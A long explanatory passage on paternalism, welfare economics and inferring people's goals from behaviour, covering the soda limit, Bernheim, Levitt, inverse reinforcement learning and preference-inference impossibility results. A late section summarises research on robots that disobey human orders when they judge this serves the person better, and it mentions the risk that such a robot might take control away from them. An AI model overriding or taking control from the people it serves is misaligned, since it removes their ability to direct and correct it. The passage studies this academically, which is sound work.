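Economists call this pattern present bias, and many of them side with the earlier judgment. Sunstein prefers not to say whether preventing the purchase concerns means or ends. He proposes asking what would give the person the most welfare over time, because he thinks this is what people really care about. In the example, counting present and future equally gives 10 − 12 = −2, so the person should not buy the soda. But the person at the counter rejects equal weighting. Sunstein's proposal may well be the best way to make policy, but policymakers who follow it can no longer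 claim to serve an end that the person has already settled on.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging, judge people's choices against the "purified" preferences they would have without their errors. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this standard conflicts with behavioural economics itself, which has found that people have no stable ranking of their options. If so, removing the errors may not reveal any preferences for the paternalist to follow.

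### The sixteen-ounce limit

In 2012, at the urging of Mayor Michael Bloomberg, New York City's Board of Health voted to stop restaurants, cinemas and some other outlets from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces, or just under half a litre. The rule was meant to reduce obesity. Sunstein regards it as mild paternalism because customers could still drink as much as they liked by buying a second cup. However, he cites a poll in which 60% of New Yorkers opposed it.

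The philosopher Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) is probably the fullest defence of measures like this. Conly favours making restaurants serve smaller portions and banning cigarettes and trans fats. She starts with a person about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he had heard her warning and refused to believe it. She argues that many everyday choices are essentially similar, because people reason badly in ways that defeat their own goals. Education has not worked well enough, since about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she was writing. Higher prices discourage some people, but a price high enough to stop everyone would amount to a ban. She concludes that the government should forbid a harmful choice whenever the benefits of a ban exceed its costs, including the frustration it causes.

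Conly presents this as means paternalism, which helps people "end up where we want to be". Her argument suits a cinema-goer who is trying to lose weight but finishes whatever is in the cup. A smaller cup would help, because the customer would have to decide to go back for a second. But some customers know how much sugar a large cola contains and think it worth having, and her argument does not suit them. The rule treats both kinds of customer alike, and the Board of Health could not tell them apart.

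According to Reason's *A Paternalist Worries About Paternalism*, which discusses Sunstein's review of Conly's book, Conly herself is ambivalent about the related policy of stopping people from buying soda with food stamps. She doubts the health benefits would be large and recognises that people really enjoy soda. In the same review, Sunstein worries that well-meant efforts to promote people's ends may mischaracterise those ends.

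The soda rule never took effect. A judge blocked it in March 2013, the day before it was due to start, and New York's highest court struck it down in June 2014, in *New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce v. New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene*. The court held that the unelected board had made policy that only the City Council could make, not that paternalism was unlawful. In the majority's view, a rule that interferes with an ordinary activity many people enjoy involves value judgments about personal autonomy and economics. The court evidently did not think the board was only helping drinkers towards ends they already had. If that were all the rule did, the board could have left the value judgments to drinkers and relied on its medical expertise.

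The philosopher Danny Scoccia makes a similar complaint about milder policies. His *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018) examines nudges against smoking and overeating. Thaler and Sunstein defend these nudges as making people better off by their own standards, but libertarian critics reply that smoking and overeating are often perfectly rational. Scoccia thinks it is hard to say whether they are, but he agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein do not take people's true preferences seriously. He thinks such nudges can be defended only by a "prudential" paternalism. This will often be ends paternalism, given what many smokers and overeaters prefer.

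A soda limit is harder to resist than a nudge, so Scoccia's charge applies to it at least as strongly. That does not make the limit wrong, since a city might reasonably decide that preventing diabetes matters more than the convenience of a single large cup. But the city would then have to defend that priority openly rather than claim that every soda drinker already accepts it.

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein 2026) sorts the participants in these debates into three camps. Coercive paternalists such as Conly think evidence of human error supports mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists such as Sunstein generally prefer nudges. Antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing, for example by teaching them statistics. Sunstein thinks that, judged by welfare alone, each camp can be right in different circumstances. If all or most people are making a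 mistake, the case for coercion is stronger. If people differ in what they want, nudges often do better than mandates. If they differ but are well informed and free from bias, there are good reasons to leave them alone.

These conditions are sensible, but applying them to soda requires knowing how many customers are making a mistake by their own standards. The Board of Health knew a good deal about sugar and obesity, but it could not work out from that how much each customer would give up for a large cola.

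### Whose ends do people serve when they restrict others?

Paternalists who don't know other people's ends have to guess them. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how people do this in a laboratory in Cologne. They gave 303 participants, whom they called Choice Architects, power over the options available to later participants, called Choosers. Each option combined a payment on the day with another six months later, and taking more money immediately meant getting less in total. One menu, for example, offered these three options:

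| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €9 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

Architects could remove any options as long as they left at least one. They could also send the Chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove an option to express disapproval. Their pay did not depend on what they removed. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and received the highest-ranked one that remained. A restriction could therefore change only what Choosers received, and could not spare them the effort of resisting temptation.

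Architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. They were more likely to remove an option if choosing it would cost the Chooser more money. About 38% of Architects never removed anything in the main part of the experiment. Those who did generally believed they were helping, and those who imposed the strictest limits expected to help the most.

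The researchers then tested whether architects were trying to protect Choosers from present bias. In some rounds, the researchers postponed every payment by a week, so no option offered immediate money. In the soda example, the person refused the drink once the pleasure was postponed. If architects had been worried about present bias, they should have removed fewer options in these rounds. Instead, they imposed slightly more patience. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, even without the usual evidence of a mistake.

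Ambuehl and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which architects might use themselves as a guide. Some might assume that others share their weaknesses, and remove the options they wish they could resist. Impatient architects would then impose the most patience. Others might assume that their own preferences are right for everyone, in which case patient architects would impose the most. The results strongly supported the second pattern. Participants' views on real policies also fit it, since light drinkers were more willing than heavy drinkers to raise alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

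Architects gave some weight to Choosers' wishes. They imposed substantially less patience on Choosers who described themselves as impatient and content than on those who were impatient and unhappy about it. The sums were small, and an experienced public health official might do better than a laboratory volunteer. But many Architects imposed their own ideals while believing that they were helping, even though they had no financial stake and could have given advice instead.

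Architects also tended to assume, wrongly, that Choosers would choose much as the architects themselves would. So although patient architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, they expected to overrule Choosers about as rarely. Accurate forecasts would have shown the patient architects that they were overruling more people than they thought. An architect who had only misjudged what others wanted would then have a reason to relax the limits, but one who thought that others ought to be patient would not.

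## Predicting what a person will like

The volunteers in Cologne often mispredicted what other people would choose. People also mispredict what they themselves will enjoy, so a machine that predicts this better might seem able to correct their ends as well as their means. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim draws a distinction that helps test this idea. In a simplified version of his example, Norma wants an apple and must choose between two closed boxes. She picks the red one, which turns out to hold a pear.

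Bernheim calls a judgment direct if it concerns outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect if it concerns the alternatives that lead to those outcomes. If Norma wants the fruit for its own sake, her preference for apples is a direct judgment, and her only mistake was in an indirect one, her choice of box.

Bernheim thinks behavioural economics has given good reasons to doubt some indirect judgments, but not direct ones. He therefore proposes that each person is the best arbiter of their own well-being when making direct judgments and correctly informed indirect judgments. An analyst who thinks Norma ought to like pears better merely has a different opinion about what makes a good life.

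Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, express the idea in a formula. A person making a choice tries to find the action *x*, among the set of available actions X, that gives the highest value of

u(g(x))

Here g gives the outcome of each action, and u is how much the person wants that outcome. Someone could criticise Norma's choice in four ways. She may have overlooked another box, which is a mistake about X. She may be wrong about what the red box holds, which is a mistake about g. She may know all of this and still fail to pick the best option. Or she may be wrong to like apples so much, which would be a fault in u. Bernheim and Taubinsky do not count the last of these as a mistake. They are also wary of blaming weakness of will. They think a critic who blames it when someone knowingly buys a large soda may simply be rejecting the buyer's u.

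They also need a way to identify mistakes without first assuming what Norma really wants, so they check whether she would choose differently if the decision were presented in another way, and whether she misunderstood her options when she made the disputed choice. Norma shows both signs, because she would take the apple if the boxes were open and she was wrong about the red box. A better predictor can help apply this test because it can show that someone has misunderstood what an action will lead to.

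### When the apple is itself a means

Bernheim then considers the case where Norma wants the apple only for the pleasure of eating it. The apple is then a means too, and her preference for apples includes a forecast, which could be wrong, that she will enjoy an apple more than a pear. Bernheim replies that if Norma has eaten enough of both fruits to know what each is like, her preference is correctly informed and still deserves deference.

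This is convincing for apples, but few people have comparable experience of divorce or emigration. In "Immune Neglect" (1998), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected a denial to make them less happy for several years. But among former assistant professors whose tenure had been decided in the past five years, those who were denied it were about as happy as those who got it. The study compared different people, so it cannot show how wrong any one person's forecast was.

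Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that Bernheim's rule of deference to direct judgments protects fewer choices than it seems to. Almost all the choices that regulators deal with involve indirect judgments, especially if one describes people's ends broadly. Sunstein also objects that Bernheim fails to distinguish whether people know what they like while they are having it from whether they know beforehand. Bernheim defends deference partly by arguing that we know how we feel and others can only guess. But someone choosing a job needs to know how they *will* feel, and an observer with data on thousands of people in that job may predict this better than they can.

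Sunstein also rejects the claim that criticism of a direct judgment is always just a difference of opinion. Some people may want things that would make their lives painful, brutal or short, and any reasonable account of a good human life might count this as a mistake. He adds that Bernheim's premise favors one side of a philosophical dispute about what welfare is. The premise fits the theory that welfare is getting what one wants. A hedonist, who thinks welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, could reject it, and so could someone who thinks that certain goods, such as friendship, improve a person's life whether or not the person wants them.

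Sunstein replaces Bernheim's premise with a working presumption that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of what will promote their own well-being, to the extent that the person is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Regulators would apply it by looking at what people choose when they have the facts, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they pay attention to everything relevant. The presumption is rebuttable, so regulators could sometimes override even an informed and unbiased choice. But Sunstein believes that many different lives can be good, and he wants regulators to hesitate for a long time before doing so.

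Bernheim anticipated parts of this. He imagines a critic who says that observed judgments are generally indirect and that faulty reasoning taints all of them. He concedes that some form of paternalism would be unavoidable if this were true, but replies that research has found problems only in limited areas. He also admits that the economist's idea of welfare may fall short of a philosophical ideal, but it has the advantage of letting each person apply their own conception of what is good.

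Bernheim even finds a use for data on happiness. If people live in the wrong place because they misjudged how a long commute would feel, reports from commuters can help predict where they would live if they understood. He treats these reports as evidence of what informed people would choose, not as a direct measure of welfare. He and Sunstein could therefore agree about the commuter. They disagree about a person who knows exactly what a short and dangerous life would be like and still wants it. Bernheim would defer to that person, whereas Sunstein would leave open the possibility of intervening.

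### Major decisions by coin toss

Sunstein asks what Bernheim would say if an analyst had data showing that people's direct judgments made them much worse off, and he cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt studied people who flipped a virtual coin to help them with a decision they were struggling to make. He recruited them through a post on his website, and their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour, according to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016). They tossed the coin more than 20,000 times in about a year. One side meant making the change and the other meant not making it, but nobody had to obey the result. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

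Participants who had made an important change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, reported being substantially happier than those who had not. This alone doesn't show that the change made them happier, since the people who quit may have been the ones with good offers elsewhere. Levitt therefore compared people whose coin toss favoured change with those whose toss favoured staying put. Because chance had divided them, the two groups should have been alike at the start. In important decisions, people whose coin favoured change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier and more satisfied with their decisions.

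A calculation with invented numbers shows what such a result can reveal. Suppose that 50% of the people whose coin favoured change go on to make it, against 40% of the others, and that their average happiness is 6.6 out of 10 against 6.5. The coin has altered the decisions of only one person in ten. If it affected happiness only by altering decisions, those people gained an average of

(6.6 − 6.5) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40) = 1 point

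The calculation does not measure how a change would affect the other nine, who would have made the same decision however the coin landed.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. But his participants were volunteers who were undecided enough to toss a coin, so his result is weak evidence about someone who firmly wants to stay in a job or a marriage. Some participants did not answer the later surveys, and those who were pleased with a change may have been more willing to reply. People who have just left a partner also have a motive to tell themselves and researchers that they were right.

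Bernheim raises a more general problem with such surveys. People decide for themselves what a 6 or a 7 means, and that meaning can shift when their lives change. Patients who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as other people, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. The assistant professors who failed to get tenure may also have changed how they use the scale, not only how they feel.

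An average can also hide large differences between people. If half of the people whose decisions the coin altered gained 4 points and the other half lost 2, the average gain would still be 1 point, but advice to make the change would be bad for the half who lost.

### Forecasts for one person

To advise people individually, a machine would have to work out who would benefit. Several studies from 2025 tested how well AI systems predict individuals, with mixed results. In "A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition", Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. The resulting system, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Most of these choices were small and made in artificial tasks.

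Predicting how a particular person would answer new questions proved harder. In "A Mega-Study of Digital Twins", Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used a language model to imitate individual members of an American survey panel, based on extensive answers each person had already given. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between the model's answers and the real people's answers averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The earlier answers helped the model predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve its predictions of their exact answers.

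In "Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being – But Not Equally Everywhere", Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four language models estimate the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from information about each person. The models captured broad patterns, such as the link between satisfaction and both health and income, but did worse for countries poorly represented in their training data.

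Newer models may well do better on all these tests, but none of the three studies tested the forecast Levitt's participants needed, which was how the same person would feel after each of two decisions. That forecast is hard to check because a person who quits a job never finds out how staying would have felt. A system therefore has to learn from other people who made different choices, and experiments that randomly assign such choices are rare.

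Suppose a system overcomes this difficulty and has a proven record of accuracy. It tells Ana that she will be a point happier in six months if she leaves her job. If she understands and believes the prediction but stays anyway, she has made no mistake by Bernheim and Taubinsky's test, because she has not misunderstood her options.

Ana might also reject a good forecast for bad reasons. In "The Surprising Power of 'Neighborly Advice'" (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. The women predicted more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had his photograph and profile. Most still thought the profile would be the better guide.

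Conly would probably want the system to do more than inform such people. In a passage Sunstein quotes, she points out that nobody is insulted by the assumption that a passer-by can't do quantum mechanics, and she wants society to be equally realistic about people's other limits. The system might reasonably show Ana its record, or urge her to talk to people who had left similar jobs. To justify forcing her out, it would have to know that she was staying because she wrongly doubted the forecast, not because she cared about something besides her happiness.

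### Can people be wrong about their ends?

Le Grand and New think governments should correct only people's choice of means. As Engelen explains, they trace bad choices to limits in people's technical ability, imagination, willpower and objectivity. Psychologists can detect such failures in the choice of means by comparing people's reasoning with an objective standard, such as logic, but Le Grand and New see no such standard for ends.

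Acland (2018) argues in *The Case for Ends Paternalism* that the principles behind means paternalism also justify correcting some ends. Rigorous social science might show that people choose ends they would prefer not to pursue if they had enough information or experience. Acland thinks that, if certain other conditions are met, steering people away from those ends can improve their well-being as they themselves would judge it. Le Grand has since acknowledged this view in a footnote.

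Acland's argument has some force because people have limited imagination. A student may want to become a surgeon without being able to imagine twenty years of night shifts. Le Grand and New could reply that she wants the career for the satisfaction it will bring, so she has only chosen a bad means. But some people value being a surgeon for its own sake. Even a student like that would have reason to reconsider if most surgeons like her wished they had done something else.

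Engelen doubts that Le Grand and New keep to their own restriction to means paternalism. For example, they support opera subsidies and present them as help with means. Engelen thinks it is at least as natural to say that the subsidies encourage people to develop a taste for culture, which would give them a new end.

Acland's appeal to experience has a weakness, though. Years in an operating theatre can teach the student what surgery is like, but they can also change what she wants. If she approves only because her ends have changed, her approval is poor evidence that her original ends were mistaken.

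In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe offers a way to limit the correction of people's ends. Anyone who calls a person's values mistaken must be measuring them against some standard. Ben-Moshe calls the standard internal if it consists of the person's own values under suitable conditions. These might be the values the person has long lived by, or those the person would hold after imagining the options fully and resolving any contradictions. A standard that comes only from society or the paternalist is external.

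Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating from what they think now, or only after a nonrational conversion or a blow to the head. Ben-Moshe finds paternalism easiest to justify when the standard consists of the person's own values and they could recognise its authority through deliberation.

Ben-Moshe's main example is Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three who is paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a riding accident. Within days, while fully able to make decisions, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues against granting his request because the shock has cut him off from his own values. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with a doctor who gives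 blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes, on the ground that society considers such religious beliefs mistaken. Both interventions override what the patient now wants, but only the intern can appeal to the patient's own values.

The intern's argument weakens with time. Ben-Moshe thinks that if Mr. R. still wants to die after talking over his situation for a long time, the doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. Groll would object even to the initial delay, because Mr. R. is a competent adult who has refused treatment.

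A machine might help by predicting what Mr. R. would conclude after months of reflection, which is a different task from predicting how satisfied he would be. He might become fairly content and still judge that he did not want to live on a ventilator. The Jehovah's Witness might enjoy many more years of life after the transfusion but always regard the transfusion as a terrible wrong.

### When satisfaction is not the end

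Bernheim and Taubinsky give an example in which what a person would enjoy most conflicts with her ends. Norma, who is now a vegan, fries her vegetables in olive oil every day. She thinks they would taste better in butter, but she believes that eating animal products is immoral. She is so forgetful that if she used butter once, she would not remember it and would attribute the better taste to fresher vegetables, so guilt would not spoil her meal. A machine that maximised her satisfaction would choose butter. Norma knows all of this and still chooses olive oil, which is not a mistake.

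In one of Sunstein's examples, John works long hours in public service, which he does not especially enjoy, because he wants to make the world better. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that his satisfaction will be 5 out of 10 if he stays and 7 if he joins a bank. If John values the good he does at 3 points on the same scale, staying scores 8 and the bank scores 7. (These numbers are invented.) John can learn from the forecast how much satisfaction he gives up by staying, and he might leave if it is more than he thought. But he cannot learn from it whether 3 is the right value to put on the good he does. A hedonist may say that the right value is zero because only experience matters, but more accurate forecasts of John's experience would not support that claim.

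A better forecast of satisfaction can therefore settle John's choice only if satisfaction is already his end. Even then, he would need to have decided how to weigh satisfaction at different times. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that people feel their lives one period at a time and may never feel the total. Someone who cares only about satisfaction might be choosing between two careers. Medicine would bring five years of training at 3 out of 10, followed by twenty years at 8. The other career would bring a steady 6.5 for all twenty-five years. If every year counts equally, medicine scores higher, 175 to 162.5. If the last twenty years count for half as much as the first five, the other career scores higher, 97.5 to 95. A machine could predict every score correctly without showing which weighting this person should use.

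## A machine that infers goals from behaviour

A machine might try to learn what a person values, such as how they weigh early years against later ones, by watching what they choose. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores outcomes as U does in the expected-utility formula, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. Economists have long worked on almost the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields.

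In 2024, Barnes and colleagues estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade time against distance, hills, safety and scenery. They know of no larger application of the method, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A route finder built this way has some evidence of how much people value a coast road. But the method assumes that people choose roughly what is best for them. If drivers take the coast road out of habit, the system will wrongly infer that they value being near the sea.

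### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Even a perfectly rational person's goals can be hard to infer. Suppose a commuter turns left at the same junction every morning to get to the office. A reward for reaching the office and a reward for turning left both predict this behaviour. Their predictions would differ only if the office moved.

Rawat and Rust give a general recipe for such empty explanations, which is to reward each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits the person's behaviour perfectly but usually differs from the true reward. Another recipe takes the true reward r(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and changes it to

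r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here *s′* is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen, γ is the weight given to the next period, and *h* can assign any number to each situation. The bonus added when the person enters a situation is subtracted when they leave, so the best plan stays the same. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, no amount of data on the person's behaviour in one environment can remove this ambiguity.

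Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments reveals its rewards, up to a constant. But researchers often assume a value for the discount factor γ, which measures how much the agent values future rewards relative to immediate ones. Someone judging whether a smoker is making a mistake cannot simply assume that value.

### The smoker

Two explanations, with invented numbers, could explain why a man smokes. On explanation A, he plans rationally, and a cigarette gives him 6 units of enjoyment and later does 5 units of harm to his health. Smoking scores 6 − 5 = +1, which is more than the 0 he would get from abstaining. On explanation B, he gets only 3 units of enjoyment and the harm is still 5, but he counts future harm at half its value when he chooses. He smokes because it seems to be worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, although it is really worth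 3 − 5 = −2.

A means paternalist who accepts explanation A will leave the smoker alone, while one who accepts explanation B will want to correct him. Even if a machine can predict every cigarette he smokes and exactly what smoking does to his lungs, its predictions don't show which explanation is true, because his behaviour and the harm to his health are the same under both. The claim that car buyers undervalue future fuel savings raises the same difficulty.

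Other choices could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that on explanation B he also halves later pleasures, as the soda drinker does, and someone offers him a cigarette for next month. He would accept on A, because 6 − 5 is still +1, but decline on B, because 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

If he declines, A is wrong, but B and another explanation, C, both remain possible. Under C, he makes no mistake. At every moment of choice he really does care half as much about whatever comes later, so a cigarette now is worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 to him. B and C predict the same choice in every situation because both include the halving, which is an error under B but part of what he wants under C.

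### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and *p* is the planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair explains a person if

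p(R) = π

where π, the policy, specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner *p* satisfies this equation. The proof is very short: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goals at all, because one can always suppose whatever mistakes would reconcile the two.

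The machine in the theorem already knows π, so it predicts the person perfectly and can't learn anything more by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

Choosing the wrong pair can be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn under the person's reward function and the reward that the machine's policy earns. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which the regret is at least half the maximum possible.

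To see why, suppose the best and worst things a machine could do for someone are 100 points apart. If its plan scores in the lower half of that range, it falls at least 50 points short of the best. A plan that scores in the upper half would also fall at least 50 points short if the person's likes and dislikes were exactly reversed, because it would then score in the lower half. The person's behaviour fits the reversed goals too, so the machine cannot rule out this loss. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and does not imply that a typical guess would be so bad. The smoker loses 1 point if the machine takes a cigarette away and A is true, and 2 points if it leaves him alone and B is true.

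### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they commonly prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule, known as Occam's razor, would find a person's goals. They measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

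| Pair | What the smoker wants | How he plans | What a helper would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | He behaves as he does whatever his goals | Nothing done to him matters |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what he does | He picks the action with the highest immediate reward | He never needs correcting |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid everything he does | He picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | He always needs correcting |

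No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains, because applying *p* to R produces that behaviour. Each of the three absurd pairs can be written as the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

A similar trick works on sensible pairs. If we reverse every reward and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of the reward function it receives, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. Explanation A would then describe a man who loses 1 point with every cigarette and plans as badly as possible. The reversals add very little to the program, so preferring the simpler explanation barely helps to tell a person's goals from their exact opposite.

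These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any pair they favour extremely short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine.

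The conjecture is open to doubt. If the brain works by combining goals with planning, a correct account of someone's goals and biases could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate their behaviour. Physics also allows absurd explanations, such as that the universe began as an empty void and its laws are just a list of everything that has happened since, yet few people conclude that physicists cannot discover the real laws. But a physicist can ignore two reversals that cancel out, because the predictions stay the same, while a paternalist has to know whether the smoker's goals favour smoking, because that decides whether helping him means supplying cigarettes or taking them away.

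### When a robot does better by disobeying

A year before that paper appeared at a conference, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gave a more hopeful account of machines that infer goals. In its model, a human supervises a robot that is trying to serve her. She knows what she wants, but the robot does not. At each step she orders an action, and the robot uses all her orders so far to estimate her goals. It then either obeys or does something else.

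The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, such as minutes saved or miles of coast, and the robot has to learn the weights. She usually orders good actions but sometimes slips. The probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to

exp(value of *a* / β)

When β is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action. When it is very large, her orders are almost random.

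Suppose that she values each minute saved at 1 point and each mile of coast at 4, and that β is 2. (These numbers are made up.) The motorway saves 10 minutes and so scores 10, while a slower road with 2 miles of coast scores 8. According to the formula, she orders the motorway 73% of the time and the coast road, by mistake, 27% of the time. A robot that has learned her weights always takes the motorway. It obeys 73% of her orders and gains her an average of 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 points per trip over a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage.

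They proved that the best possible robot, which acts on the average of the goals that a person's orders leave possible, never does worse on average than a robot that obeys blindly. The best possible robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders reveal less about the person's goals.

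This all assumes the robot's list of features includes everything she cares about. Suppose the list leaves out scenery. She is choosing between the same motorway and a road with 5 miles of coast, which is worth 20 points to her, and she orders the coast road 99% of the time. The robot can interpret these orders only as slips or as a dislike of saving time. If it treats them as slips and takes the motorway, she loses about 9.9 points per trip compared with what she would get if it obeyed.

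Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still gained an advantage. It is therefore safer to give a robot too many things a person might care about than too few.

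Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is too short. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the goals it would infer from that order alone would lead it to obey. If it would often have disobeyed, its list is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check reduced the harm from missing features and did not worsen results when the list was complete. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

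Inferring goals is easier in the model than it would be with the smoker, because the supervisor's mistakes are random and tend to average out. The smoker, who gives later harms half their weight, makes the same mistake every day. A robot that expected only random mistakes would take his steady habit as strong evidence that he wants to smoke, and might order him more cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to a danger in the argument for disobedience. If a robot serves an irrational person better by overruling some of their orders, it may serve them better still by taking control away from them.

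### Assuming a known bias

One reply is to tell the machine in advance which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a mathematical model of present bias. In a simple version, people divide the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because 110 ÷ 2 is 55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110 ÷ 32 is slightly more than 100 ÷ 31.

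Evans and colleagues tested their program on a simulated person who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard method would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. The program allowed for the possibility that people set out for the café and give in to temptation on the way, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. When the researchers showed similar journeys to 120 volunteers, the volunteers also rated explanations based on temptation as the most plausible. This is evidence that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but both could rest on the same mistaken assumption.

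The approach works only if the assumed bias is the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not decide as a method assumes, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that even a discount rate fitted to someone's behaviour may be an artefact of the method.

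A machine could instead try to discover which bias a person has. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users who repeatedly choose among options that succeed or fail, and who learn from the results. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but a biased customer remembers half of the bad meals as good. That customer thinks 75% of the meals are good, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased customer of a restaurant where 75% of them are. Classifiers trained on 10,000 records of each kind of user, with up to 800 choices per record, were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

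Better knowledge of outcomes helps here. A machine that knew how often the restaurant served good meals could tell the two customers apart. Such knowledge would not help with explanations B and C of the smoker, because the machine already knows the facts in that case.

Biechy and colleagues also showed that a machine can detect confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes, if it intervenes by making the user's chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. But the test does not detect every bias, and nobody has tried it on people. Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

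People who are still finding out what they like pose a related problem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider learners whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. By watching such a learner, a machine can learn which option is best for them, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of their reward function. If a film fan settles on thrillers, the machine learns that thrillers come first, but not whether comedies are a close or distant second. A paternalist needs to know this, because most interventions involve giving up some of one thing for more of another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could recover more of the reward function only by assuming that the learner comes to choose better options more often in a particular mathematical pattern, which is again an assumption about the planner.

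### Asking the person

Asking the smoker would not settle what his goals are. If he says that he wishes he cared more about his future health, that supports B over C. But his answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes him tell doctors what they want to hear would explain it equally well. To believe him, the machine has to assume that his words are a better guide to his goals than his purchases are. That is often sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

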